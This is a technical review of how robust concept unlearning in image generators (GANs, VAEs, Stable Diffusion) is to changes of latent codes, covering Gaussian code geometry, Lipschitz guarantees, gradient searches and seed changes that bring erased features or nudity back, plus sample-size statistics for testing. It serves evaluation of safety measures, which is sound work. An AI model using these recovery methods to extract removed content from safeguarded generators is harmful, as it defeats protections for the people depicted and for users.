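# Robustness of concept unlearning in generative models to perturbations of latent codes

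## Latent codes and the removal of a concept

Concept unlearning, or concept erasure, means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces some chosen content, such as one person's face, a painter's style, an object, or a whole class of image such as nudity. Developers use it because retraining a large model without the unwanted material is very expensive and often fails to remove that material anyway. The generators discussed here all turn a latent code, which is a vector of numbers, into a picture. A different code gives a different picture, so a model can pass a test on one code and fail on another, and there are far too many codes to test them all.

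Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, describe this failure in text-to-image models, which make an image from a user's prompt and a random code. The software computes the code from a number called a seed, and a safety test may fix the seed so that other people can repeat the test. When the researchers changed only the seed, without attacking the model or rewording the prompt, nudity that had seemed gone came back, in up to 55 per cent of images for the weakest unlearning method they tried. They call this pattern "probabilistic forgetting". A claim that a model has forgotten something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the codes for which it holds.

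### How generators use codes

In ordinary use, codes come from a distribution called the prior. The form of a code and its prior both depend on the kind of generator.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains two networks together. The encoder maps an image to a normal distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. To make a new image, one runs only the decoder, on a code drawn from a simple prior. This is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the code's entries are independent, each with mean zero and variance one.

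A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator learns against a second network that distinguishes generated pictures from real ones, and only the generator is used after training. Early GANs drew their codes from a uniform distribution and later ones from a standard Gaussian, according to *StyleGenes* (2023). *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, in which an eight-layer network first maps the Gaussian noise z to a second code w, which then controls the picture. Both codes have 512 numbers.

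A generator that works directly from z has to fit a fixed Gaussian to the training data. If the data contain no long-haired men, no region of z should produce them, so the generator has to warp the space to close the gap, which affects what it means for two codes to be close. The mapping network from z to w can undo much of this warping because the density of w is learned rather than fixed in advance. For this reason, researchers who remove faces from StyleGAN-type models mostly work with w, although they give up a known prior by doing so. StyleGAN also adds fresh noise at every layer, but this noise changes only details such as the placement of single hairs, not identity or pose, so a test of face unlearning has to vary z or w.

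Latent diffusion models, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs, take a longer route. During training a VAE encoder compresses each image to a smaller array z₀. The training procedure then mixes in Gaussian noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a timestep t:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t increases. A network receives z_t, the timestep and the text prompt, and learns to predict ε. To generate an image, the software draws a vector z_T of pure Gaussian noise, and the network removes a little of the noise at each step, guided by the prompt. The VAE decoder then turns the resulting z₀ into pixels. With a deterministic sampler, z_T and the prompt together determine the image.

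In unlearning, the latent code of a diffusion model means the starting noise z_T, not the compressed picture z₀. Papers in this field often call this vector the "seed", though strictly the seed is only the number that determines it. In a VAE or an unconditional GAN, the code alone determines whether the concept appears. In a text-to-image model, the code and the prompt determine this together, so a forbidden prompt can produce a harmless-looking image with one starting noise and not with another.

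Inversion finds a code from which the model reproduces a given image. For a GAN, a separate network commonly estimates the code, while for a diffusion model, a standard method follows the denoising steps backwards. The recovered code is approximate, and *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* (2023) notes that the true code is hard to obtain. Inversion also works on photographs from outside the training set, which is why Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, treat a face generator as a privacy risk even to people whose pictures it was never trained on.

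### What unlearning minimises

Most methods that unlearn by further training minimise a sum of two losses. One penalises the model when a code still leads to the concept, and the other penalises it for changing anything else. Let F be the codes whose images should change, R the codes whose images should stay as they were, and θ the model's weights. Then the objective is

L(θ) = [mean over z in F of forget(θ, z)] + λ · [mean over z in R of retain(θ, z)]

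where λ sets the balance between removal and retention, that is, how well the model still produces everything else.

Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, give a version whose terms are easy to interpret. To remove fringes from a face generator, for example, they sort generated faces into those with a fringe and those without, average the codes in each group, and use the difference between the averages as the direction in code space that represents a fringe. During training, they draw random codes from the prior and measure how far each one extends along this direction. Codes below a threshold belong to R, and the loss for each is the pixel difference between the new generator's picture and the old one's. Codes above the threshold belong to F. They shift each of these back along the fringe direction to the threshold, give the shifted code to the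 old generator, and train the new generator to produce the resulting picture from the unshifted code. The method works only as well as a single direction separates fringes from the rest of the face.

When the concept to remove is a person, F can contain a single forgotten code, the latent code of an image whose content is to be removed. Seo and colleagues get this code by inverting one photograph, and they use random codes in their retention loss. *SUGAR* (2025) removes many people from one model. When it works from photographs, it builds both sets by inversion, one with codes for the faces to forget and the other with codes for faces to keep.

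In diffusion models, F consists of pairs of a prompt and a generated image. Each training step samples a prompt from a forbidden list and starting noise from the Gaussian, and the forgetting loss is computed on the image that the current model generates from them. F therefore changes with every update. Exact minimisation would have to account for this dependence through the whole chain of denoising steps. As Komaei Koma and colleagues explain, existing methods avoid this computation by treating each generated image as a constant.

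The forgetting loss usually either steers the model away from the concept, for instance by raising the model's error on images that show it, or maps the concept to a substitute. It might map "nudity" to "person", one face to another, or the code for a face with a fringe to the code for the same face without one. *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* gives a reason to prefer substitutes in GANs. Every code has to produce some image, and deleting the image at one code would break the continuity of the space around it.

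Either way, both terms are averages that training estimates from a limited number of codes. The loss can be high on a few codes even when the average is low, and an average over F doesn't measure the loss on codes outside F, so the concept may still appear with some seeds.

### Three kinds of robustness

Robust removal can mean that the concept stays absent after a small change to a given latent code, when a new code is drawn from the prior, or under a deliberate search for any code that still produces it. These are different properties, but a result on one is often cited as if it established another.

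Small-step robustness concerns a particular code z, typically a forgotten one. The tester adds a vector δ of length at most ε and checks whether the concept reappears in the image from z + δ. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) defines perturbations of the latent code the same way, though it studies generators with a built-in layer of named concepts, not unlearning. The codes within distance ε form a neighbourhood of z, so the word "nearby" fits only this one of the three tests. For faces, Seo and colleagues explain that slight changes to a person's code still give images of a similar identity, so unlearning only that code does not remove the person from the model.

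Testers mostly sample the perturbation δ at random, which measures the effect of a typical step, but a guarantee for the whole neighbourhood of a code would have to cover the worst one. Finding the concept absent at separate codes also does not show that it is absent between them. Karras and colleagues note that a feature absent at both ends of a straight line through code space may appear in the middle.

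Fresh-draw robustness concerns the probability that a code drawn from the prior, rather than one near a particular code, produces the concept with a given prompt. This probability applies to ordinary use of a text-to-image model, since each new image normally starts from new noise. Small tests measure it poorly. If one code in a hundred still produces the concept, a test with twenty independent draws misses it about 82 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 draws.

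Search robustness concerns whether a suitable code exists at all. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues test it by inversion. Assuming full access to the unlearned model's weights, they look for starting noise that reproduces a given picture of the removed concept. Their criterion is that no code should be both reasonably likely under the prior and able to yield a high-quality image of the concept. They include likelihood because a strong enough inversion method can force unusual pictures out of unlikely codes. The codes they recovered were about as likely as those of ordinary images.

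If no code yields the concept, then no small step and no fresh draw can yield it either. Neither of these weaker properties implies the other or the first. A method may map the whole neighbourhood of one person's code to a stranger and leave the person intact at some distant code. A model that shows the concept on only one draw in a million may still have a neighbourhood in which every picture shows it, because in a space with thousands of dimensions such a region holds almost none of the prior's probability. Komaei Koma and colleagues, whose evidence comes from fresh draws, state that their method reduces re-emergence but does not certify the worst case.

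Rewording the prompt and retraining the weights of an unlearned model are separate tests again.

### Lengths and distances of Gaussian codes

For diffusion models, a few facts about Gaussian vectors determine what counts as a small step between latent codes, and the result differs from what intuition from two or three dimensions suggests.

Most of the diffusion experiments on this subject use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available text-to-image model. Its codes are arrays of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, so the dimension d is 16,384. Each number has mean zero and variance one, so the expected squared length of a code is d, and the length itself is close to √d, which is 128. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that the variance of this length never exceeds 2 in any dimension. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image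 generation*, report that it settles near 0.5 at high dimension. More than 99 draws in 100 therefore have a length between 126 and 130, so nearly all the codes used in practice lie in a thin shell far from the origin.

The difference between two independent draws X and Y has variance two in each coordinate, so their expected squared distance is 2d. The distance itself is close to √(2d), or about 181 for Stable Diffusion. In Wegner's simulation of 100 random points in 10,000 dimensions, the average distance was 141.50, against a predicted 141.42. The inner product of two draws has mean zero and standard deviation √d, so in Stable Diffusion the angle between them is typically within half a degree of a right angle. The distance therefore roughly follows from Pythagoras' theorem, since each draw has length about 128 and 128² + 128² is roughly 181².

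A new seed is therefore a large perturbation. It moves the code by 1.4 times the code's own length and leaves it pointing in an unrelated direction. Repeated draws will never land nearby either. To come within 100 of a given code, a draw would need to be at an angle of about 46 degrees or less to it, which is some 89 standard deviations from what chance produces.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the code moves the code by about 128σ, so the step can be any size. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the code, so it also lengthens the code to about 128 · √(1 + σ²).

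| Change to a Stable Diffusion 1.4 code | Distance moved | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with σ = 0.01 | 1.3 | 128.0 |
| Noise with σ = 0.1 | 12.8 | 128.6 |
| Noise with σ = 0.5 | 64 | 143 |
| Independent new draw | 181 | 128 |
| Every sign reversed | 256 | 128 |

The last column matters because the model has trained only on codes from the shell. Samuel and colleagues varied the length of a code while keeping its direction fixed. Image quality fell on both sides of 128, as measured by FID (how far generated images differ from real ones) and by a classifier's accuracy on the images. The midpoint of a straight line between two codes has a length of only about 90, and images from such points tended to be flat or mere noise. A tester of unlearning who takes large steps without restoring the length may therefore see the concept vanish simply because the model now generates all images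 badly.

Under the Gaussian distribution, the likelihood of a latent code z depends only on its length ‖z‖, since the negative log-density is (d/2) · log 2π + ‖z‖²/2. All codes of length 128 are therefore equally likely, whatever they depict and however far apart they are, and codes shorter than typical ones have a higher density. The preprint of *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) shows images for the prompt "cat" generated from codes that share one direction but range in length from 0 to 180. The all-zero code has a negative log-density of about 15,000, where lower means more likely, compared with 23,200 for a code of length 128. It still produces a poor image, because such codes almost never occur in training. A sensible likelihood test therefore compares a recovered code's score with those of typical draws instead of favoring the lowest score.

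For a GAN whose latent code z has 512 Gaussian numbers, the same formulas give a length of about 22.6 and a distance of 32 between draws. These formulas do not apply to the code w, because its lengths and distances depend on what the mapping network has learned. A step of size 15 in w is therefore not comparable to a step of size 15 in the starting noise of Stable Diffusion.

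## Small changes to a latent code

A generator and a concept detector together map a latent code to one number, the detector's score for the generated image. If this score changes slowly as the code moves, a failure to detect the concept at one code also covers nearby codes, including untested ones. For most deep generators, the region this argument covers is tiny or unknown, so researchers test small steps from a code instead. Their results depend heavily on how they choose the direction of each step.

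### The safe radius

Let s(z) be the score at code z, and let the detector report the concept whenever the score reaches a threshold τ. Suppose that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|s(z) − s(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

The number L is called the Lipschitz constant. If z scores m below the threshold τ, a code at distance r from z scores at most τ − m + L · r, so all codes within a radius of m/L are safe. With a margin m of 0.4, this radius is 4 units if L is 0.1 and 0.04 units if L is 10. In a text-to-image model, the prompt has to stay fixed because the score depends on it too.

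*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the same guarantee for classifiers with several classes. The margin is then the difference between the two highest scores, and with Euclidean distance the radius is the margin divided by √2 · L. The paper points out that a stable verdict can still be wrong. If the detector misses a person's face at z, the guarantee means only that it will also miss the face at latent codes within the radius. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), this is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from L and the margin alone, so guaranteeing a larger one requires more information about the network.

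Every ordinary feed-forward network has a Lipschitz constant L, but training does not reveal its value. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper limit, but Brau and colleagues warn that this limit is usually far too high. For example, if each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, although hardly any input meets the worst case in every layer. A margin of 0.4 would then certify a radius of 0.0000004, in a space where two Stable Diffusion codes typically lie 181 units apart. Exact checking is impractical for large models because the problem is NP-complete for common networks, and the computation required grows too quickly with network size.

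One could instead build the network so that L is small from the start, and for classifiers this works. Generators are harder. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that a GAN or VAE needs a large Lipschitz constant to reproduce data that fall into well-separated clusters. Gaussian codes fill their space without gaps. If the data have a gap, the generator has to jump it within a thin band of codes, and two codes on either side of the band give very different pictures. For two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, they derive

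L ≥ σ · exp(D² / 8σ²)

With σ = 1, the right-hand side is 7.4 for D = 4, about 90 for D = 6 and nearly 3,000 for D = 8. The bound is weaker when the clusters hold unequal shares of the data. If one holds 1 per cent, these figures fall by a factor of about 15, so a rare remnant of a concept requires less steepness than a common concept does. Some concepts, such as a fringe that shades gradually into a bare forehead, have no gap around them.

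The bound also uses the global L, which is set by the steepest place in the whole space, so it cannot show whether a code far from any such band has a wide safe region around it. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), which studies models that imitate recorded behaviour, derives a similar limit and extends it to VAE decoders: a model forced to be so smooth that its L is too small drops some of the clusters altogether.

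Diffusion models partly escape this problem. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, these models fitted separated clusters while the denoising network kept a fairly small Lipschitz constant. But generating an image takes many passes through that network, and their constants multiply. Fifty passes with a constant of 1.1 each allow a small change in the latent code to grow by a factor of up to about 117. The theorem applies to any Lipschitz map that starts from Gaussian noise, so the full chain of passes must still have a large constant to fit separated clusters.

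The closest thing to a guarantee for an unlearned diffusion model concerns changes to the text embedding, the list of numbers that encodes the prompt, rather than to the latent code. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examines how likely the concept is to return when these changes are bounded. According to the paper, an exact answer would require testing every permitted change with every possible draw of the sampler's noise, using a detector that never errs.

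### Random steps and worst-case steps

Without a usable L, a tester has to try steps and look at the pictures. Suppose, as an illustration, that a code has 512 dimensions and that the removed concept begins 2 units away in one particular direction, behind a flat boundary. A step of length 5 in a random direction spreads over all 512 dimensions, so it typically moves the code only 5/√512, or about 0.22 units, towards or away from the boundary. A worst-case step goes straight towards the boundary, so a step of length 5 ends well inside the concept, and a step of just over 2 is enough to reach it.

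A random step of length 5 would have to go nine times further in that direction than is typical to cross the boundary, and the chance of this is below one in 10²⁰. A tester could draw a million such steps, find no failure, and report that the concept stays absent within 5 units, even though the safe radius is 2. The gap widens with dimension. In Stable Diffusion, where the latent code has 16,384 numbers, a random step of length 5 typically moves the code only 0.04 units in any chosen direction.

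In the same example, random small steps reveal little about ordinary use. If the code lies at the average position along the critical direction, the concept begins two standard deviations away, so about 2.3 per cent of fresh draws from the prior will show it, even though the million small steps would have missed it.

Worst-case changes rarely occur by chance but take little computation to find, as Brau and colleagues observe of classifiers. The gradient of the detector's score indicates which way to move each number in the code, and a program can follow it for a few dozen steps. If this search finds the concept at distance 2, the safe radius is less than 2. An unsuccessful search does not prove that a distance is safe, because a better search may succeed. Brau and colleagues note that many defences for classifiers looked sound until someone improved the attack.

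### Removing a feature along one direction

The method of Moon and colleagues acts on this kind of critical direction, the difference between the mean latent codes of pictures with and without the feature. A user can sort the pictures, but in most of the experiments a classifier sorted them, with 5,000 pictures for each face model. Let u be this direction, scaled to length one.

The position of a code z along u is its projection p(z) = u · z, and the threshold t is an average of the projections in the two groups. For a code with p(z) ≥ t, the shifted code on the threshold is

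ẑ = z − (p(z) − t) · u

Let f be the old generator and g the new one, which begins as a copy of f. Training compares g(z) with f(z) for codes below the threshold and with f(ẑ) for codes above it. Above the threshold, the loss combines the pixel difference with a term that falls as the two images become more alike in luminance, contrast and structure. Moon and colleagues add this term because training on pixel differences alone tends to produce blurred images. A weight α multiplies the whole loss for these codes.

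If training succeeded perfectly, g would be the old generator f with the code's coordinate along u capped at t. Any code beyond t would give the picture that f makes at the threshold, so the worst-case step in the illustration would achieve nothing. But g is still vulnerable because some codes below the threshold produce a fringe anyway, and the training loss rewards g for keeping it.

Such codes exist because the direction separates the feature imperfectly. In ProgGAN, a GAN that learns faces at gradually increasing resolution, a code with a fringe has a larger projection onto it than a code without one in 89.1 per cent of random pairs. For beards, the figure is 80.6 per cent.

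To measure removal, Moon and colleagues generated 10,000 random images from each model and used a classifier to count those with the feature. They trained the comparison models in the last column of the table on data without the feature. They could not train one for StyleGAN because its face dataset has no labels for these features. VDVAE is a VAE with many layers of latent codes.

| Model and feature | Original | Unlearned | Comparison model |
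|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, fringe | 4.48% | 0.26% | – |
| StyleGAN, beard | 21.96% | 1.37% | – |
| StyleGAN, hat | 2.10% | 0.12% | – |
| StyleGAN, glasses | 6.16% | 0.19% | – |
| ProgGAN, fringe | 6.74% | 0.42% | 0.49% |
| ProgGAN, beard | 3.02% | 1.01% | 0.98% |
| VDVAE, fringe | 3.36% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| VDVAE, beard | 7.22% | 2.41% | 1.09% |

In StyleGAN, the number of pictures with fringes fell from about 448 in 10,000 to 26. Even when a model is trained without beards, the classifier finds them in about 1 per cent of its pictures, and some of those may be errors. ProgGAN's 1.01 per cent is therefore about as low as this test can measure, but VDVAE's unlearning fell short, with beards in 2.41 per cent of pictures.

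Removal reduced image quality somewhat. FID rose from 20.97 to 25.88 for fringes in StyleGAN and from 48.05 to 49.82 in ProgGAN. Part of this rise is an artefact of computing FID against the full training set, which still contains fringes. The weight α controls the trade-off between removal and image quality. For fringes in the GAN trained on the CelebA faces, α = 1 left the feature in 5.36 per cent of images at an FID of 48.41, and α = 5 left it in 0.01 per cent at 50.57.

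Moving a code along a single direction can also change more than the intended feature. Thirteen participants compared pictures from the same code before and after the removal of glasses. They saw no other changes in 45 per cent of cases, one or two in 43 per cent, and more than two in 12 per cent. Moon and colleagues attribute this to age, since people with glasses in the training photographs tend to be older and the direction for glasses therefore also points towards old age.

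### A gradient search around 10,000 codes

These percentages all come from random codes. To test what a deliberate search can find near a code, Moon and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) on a ProgGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution photographs of celebrities, with fringes again as the feature to remove. At each step, the program calculated how changing each number in the code would affect the classifier's fringe score. It then moved every number by 0.02 in the direction that raised the score, and moved any number that was more than a fixed distance from its starting value back to that limit. It took 50 steps from each of 10,000 random codes, on both the original model and the unlearned one.

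This kind of search can make the classifier that guides it detect a fringe that isn't in the picture. Moon and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier, from a different random seed, to count the fringes afterwards.

| | Original model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a fringe, before the search | 3.54% | 0.96% |
| Images with a fringe, after the search | 14.28% | 5.54% |
| FID before the search | 23.54 | 24.00 |
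| FID after the search | 44.25 | 38.39 |

Moon and colleagues emphasise that the unlearned model gives fewer fringes than the original both before and after the search. But the search makes fringes nearly six times as common in the unlearned model, compared with four times in the original. After the search, the unlearned model's rate is 5.54 per cent, above the original's 3.54 per cent without a search, so someone who can choose the codes gets fringes from the unlearned model more often than an ordinary user got them from the original.

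The paper doesn't make clear how far the codes moved. Its text limits the change to each number to 0.1, but the formula beside it gives a limit of 1. Fifty moves of 0.02 add up to exactly 1, so a limit of 1 would have had no effect, whereas a limit of 0.1 would take effect after five moves in the same direction. For a code of 512 numbers, the usual size for ProgGAN, a limit of 0.1 allows a total distance of up to 2.3 units. A limit of 1 allows up to 22.6 units, which is a large change because it equals the typical length of a code. The sharp rise in FID perhaps suggests that the larger limit was used, but it doesn't prove it.

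The search also looks weak. It produced a fringe from only 14.28 per cent of codes in the original model, which had unlearned nothing, and a rough calculation suggests that much more was possible. If a flat boundary separated the codes that produce fringes, 3.54 per cent of the prior, from the rest, it would lie about 1.8 units from the average code. Even with the limit of 0.1, the best-aimed step would typically move a code about 1.8 units towards the boundary and carry roughly half of all codes across. Either the real boundary is far from flat or much of the search went into changes that merely fooled the first classifier. Apart from errors by the second classifier, the 5.54 per cent for the unlearned model is therefore a minimum for what a search within these limits could achieve.

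Moon and colleagues warn that larger steps may carry a code far outside the distribution on which the model trained. The concern is sound for the larger limit. Shifting every number by 1, in a pattern unrelated to the code, lengthens the code from 22.6 to about 32, a length that the prior almost never produces. A fringe found there would have little bearing on ordinary use. However, two independent draws from the prior also lie about 32 units apart, and both are typical, so a search could cover long distances if it rescaled the code to its normal length after each move. The warning is therefore a reason to control the code's length, not to limit the search to a particular distance. It matters even less if an attacker runs the model directly, because the attacker can then use unlikely codes.

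The choice of classifier limits the experiment. In the main test, the same classifier picked the pictures that define u and counted the fringes that remained, so any style of fringe it fails to recognise is missing from both the direction and the count. The study with 13 participants gives some reassurance, as they saw glasses in StyleGAN's pictures 93 per cent less often after unlearning, close to the classifier's 97 per cent. However, results for fringes were quite different in two networks of the same type. Unlearning cut fringes by 94 per cent in the main ProgGAN test but by only 73 per cent in the model used for the search. The cause is uncertain because the two models were trained on different photographs.

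The tested features are also easy cases: fringes, beards, hats, glasses, and the thickness and slant of handwritten digits. A person's identity involves the whole face, and these experiments give no evidence that one direction could capture it.

### Failure as a function of distance

A better test would measure how often the concept returns at each of several distances from a latent code. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for an unlearned generator.

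*LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of small changes to a latent code. Its method removes a person from a face generator by adding small trainable layers whose output follows a differential equation. Like several other methods, it also trains on codes near the forgotten one. The paper adds Gaussian noise to the latent codes at test time and compares the results with those of GUIDE, the method of Seo and colleagues. Identity similarity (ID) is a score of how alike two faces are, computed with a recognition network, so a lower value means better forgetting. The ID values here are averages over other photographs of the forgotten person. FID compares each generator with its own state before unlearning.

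| | ID without noise | ID with noise | FID without noise | FID with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.23 | 0.21 | 7.44 | 8.11 |
| LEGATO | 0.18 | 0.17 | 6.09 | 6.98 |

The noise did not bring the person back under either method. Chen and colleagues describe LEGATO as significantly more robust than GUIDE, but it was already ahead without noise, and noise raised its FID by 0.89, compared with 0.67 for GUIDE. They do not state the size of the noise, so we cannot tell how far the latent codes moved. The steps were also random, and random steps can easily miss a nearby failure, as the 512-dimensional example shows.

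Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness to a property of differential equations, which is that paths starting at different points never meet. This keeps two codes distinct but doesn't ensure that their pictures stay similar. The inequality in their proof allows the gap between two paths to grow by a factor of e^(LT), where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the equation and T is the time over which it runs. The paper gives no measured value for L, but LEGATO uses T = 1.6, so if L were 5, the gap could grow almost 3,000-fold.

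*SUGAR* measures how damage to faces that should be retained relates to distance from a forgotten code, so it tests retention. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) adds varying amounts of extra noise during the denoising steps. With a standard deterministic sampler, the erased concepts appeared close to 0 per cent of the time, and the extra noise made them more recognisable across 13 concepts and three erasure methods. Because this noise enters throughout generation, the amount added does not correspond to a distance from the starting code.

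For Stable Diffusion, robustness has been measured best at a distance of about 181 units, which separates two independent draws of starting noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested this distance by changing the starting noise while keeping the prompt fixed. Testing shorter distances would require random steps and a gradient search at each distance, with the code rescaled to its normal length. Running the same search on the original model, which certainly contains the concept, would show whether the search is strong enough to find it.

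## The same prompt with new starting noise

A user who asks for another picture from the same prompt gets new starting noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured how this change affects nine unlearning methods.

### One seed against twenty

The researchers picked 200 prompts at random from the nudity section of the *Six-CD* benchmark (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Each unlearned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 made one image per prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 more per prompt with random seeds, for 4,000 random-seed images per model. The Open-NSFW2 classifier scored every image for nudity, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure. To get the re-emergence rate, the researchers dropped the prompts that had failed with the fixed seed and counted failures among the random-seed images for the remaining prompts.

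One of the nine methods, SAFREE, adjusts the encoded prompt during generation without changing the model's weights. UCE and MACE edit the attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. The other six train the model further. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts, and higher is better. The prompts used for this score are harmless rewordings of the benchmark's prompts. The figures are means over ten runs.

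| Method | Failures, 1 seed (of 200) | Failures, 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Re-emergence | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 169 | 3,408 | 70% | 0.247 | 17.83 |
| FMN | 152 | 3,245 | 55% | 0.240 | 17.71 |
| SAFREE | 82 | 1,436 | 31% | 0.240 | 18.19 |
| UCE | 71 | 1,339 | 25% | 0.241 | 18.12 |
| EAP | 65 | 1,142 | 25% | 0.236 | 16.70 |
| MACE | 61 | 1,235 | 22% | 0.244 | 18.82 |
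| RECELER | 39 | 693 | 12% | 0.237 | 18.66 |
| ESD | 28 | 510 | 7% | 0.221 | 18.49 |
| ACE | 28 | 491 | 4% | 0.236 | 18.45 |
| SalUn | 4 | 88 | 1% | 0.200 | 22.97 |

Testing with more seeds does not generally raise the measured failure rate. ESD, which trains the model to steer away from the concept, fails on 14.0 per cent of images with the fixed seed and on 12.75 per cent with 20 seeds. Across the table, the rate falls for six methods and rises for three, never by much more than five percentage points. This is expected because the fixed seed is itself a draw from the prior, and 200 prompts are enough for a rough estimate of the average.

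A prompt that gives a clean picture on one seed can still produce nudity on another, so a single result per prompt doesn't show which prompts are safe. With ESD, 172 prompts gave a clean picture on the fixed seed, but 7 per cent of the images generated from them with new noise contained nudity.

FMN's re-emergence rate of 55 per cent is the highest among the unlearning methods, but it is less alarming than it sounds because it covers only 48 of the 200 prompts. FMN had already failed on the other 152 with the fixed seed, so it was clearly not a success. The original model, which has unlearned nothing, also gives a clean image for 31 prompts with the fixed seed, and 70 per cent of the images made from those prompts with other seeds show nudity. SalUn has the lowest re-emergence rate, 1 per cent, but also the worst image quality and the worst match to harmless prompts. Although SalUn changes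 only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the concept, part of its low rate may reflect a damaged generator.

### From one clean image to a safe prompt

Suppose that every image from ESD's 172 passing prompts had the same independent 7 per cent chance of showing nudity. The probability of at least one failure in 20 images would then be

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

so about 132 of the 172 prompts would fail somewhere in the 20 images.

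The real number is almost certainly lower, because some prompts fail more often than others. If one prompt in ten failed 70 per cent of the time and the others never did, the average would still be 7 per cent. But only one prompt in ten would ever fail, and each of those would count once, however often it failed.

ESD's failure rate appears to differ greatly between prompts. At a 7 per cent failure rate, the 172 prompts that passed the first time account for about 240 failures. The whole test had 510, so if both counts come from the same 20 seeds, the remaining 28 prompts produced about 270 failures in 560 images, or nearly half. A tester can therefore learn something about a prompt from one ESD image. One image is much less informative for EAP, where the same calculation gives failure rates of 36 per cent for prompts that failed the first time and 25 per cent for prompts that passed.

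A beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary between zero and one, gives a rough correction. When fitted to ESD's average and its re-emergence rate, it implies that about a third of the passing prompts, roughly 57 of the 172, would fail at least once in 20 images. This is an estimate because the published figures are averages, not counts for each prompt.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports how often the same prompt gave unsafe images with different seeds, though for a model its researchers trained from scratch, not an unlearned one. They generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, and 15.6 per cent of the images were unsafe. Of the prompts, 57 per cent never gave an unsafe image, 40 per cent did with some seeds, and 2 per cent did with every seed. If every prompt had had the same 15.6 per cent rate, 93 per cent of them would have given at least one unsafe image.

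Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute "probabilistic forgetting" to unlearning methods that draw noise at random during training and make too few updates to cover all the relevant latent codes. But output depends on the seed even without unlearning. Ren and colleagues had already defined a prompt's "effectiveness" as the share of seeds with which it yields unwanted content, and found that most prompts in a widely used earlier collection scored low. *No Safe Dose* studied a model that had not undergone unlearning, and still describes its unsafe output as "a probabilistic property of generation, not a fixed set of prompts".

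Unlearning can be described more simply as lowering the probability that a prompt produces the concept. The benchmark's prompts give nudity in 85 per cent of images from the original Stable Diffusion and 13 per cent after ESD, so a single image from the unlearned model usually doesn't reveal the concept. Ren and colleagues sensibly offer subsets without ineffective prompts, because testing removal on images that would have been clean anyway wastes computation. But partial unlearning makes the effective prompts ineffective, and the fixed-seed test then loses most of its power to detect the concept.

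### How many images a test needs

If a prompt's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent images all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that n clean images leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Images from one prompt, all clean | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
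| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A prompt that fails one time in seven can still produce twenty clean images in a row. A tester needs 42 images to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a prompt that fails 7 per cent of the time.

These numbers apply to one prompt. For estimating the average failure rate over all prompts, adding prompts is a better use of computation than adding seeds. If failure rates vary between prompts as much as the ESD figures imply, 200 prompts with one image each give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Making 20 images per prompt reduces this only to 1.6 points, while using the same 4,000 images on 4,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.5. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the usual success measure as an average over prompts, with one image per prompt. This is an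 efficient way to estimate the average, but it gives no basis for calling any single prompt safe.

Researchers who study unlearning in language models have met the same problem. Their tests mostly let the model choose the likeliest next word every time, which gives one fixed answer, whereas deployed systems sample. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that models which pass the fixed test give up the forgotten information when sampled repeatedly. They propose to report the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. With a detector that only says yes or no, this is the probability of at least one leak in k tries, and for a question with c leaks in n recorded answers they estimate it by

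1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula carries over to images directly. A prompt with 2 failures in 20 images would fail within 5 images about 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over prompts, this would give a figure that the re-emergence rate leaves out, namely how many prompts fail within a given number of tries.

Some apparent leaks are lucky guesses, so the test needs a control. In an example from *Leak@k*, a model retrained without the relevant text still gave the correct new number of a Polish bus route in at least one of 64 samples. Image tests have a similar problem with false alarms from the detector. If a detector wrongly flags one clean image in 200, it has a 78 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 300 images from a model with no trace of the concept. People therefore need to check the flagged images in tests with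 hundreds of seeds.

### How much depends on the detector

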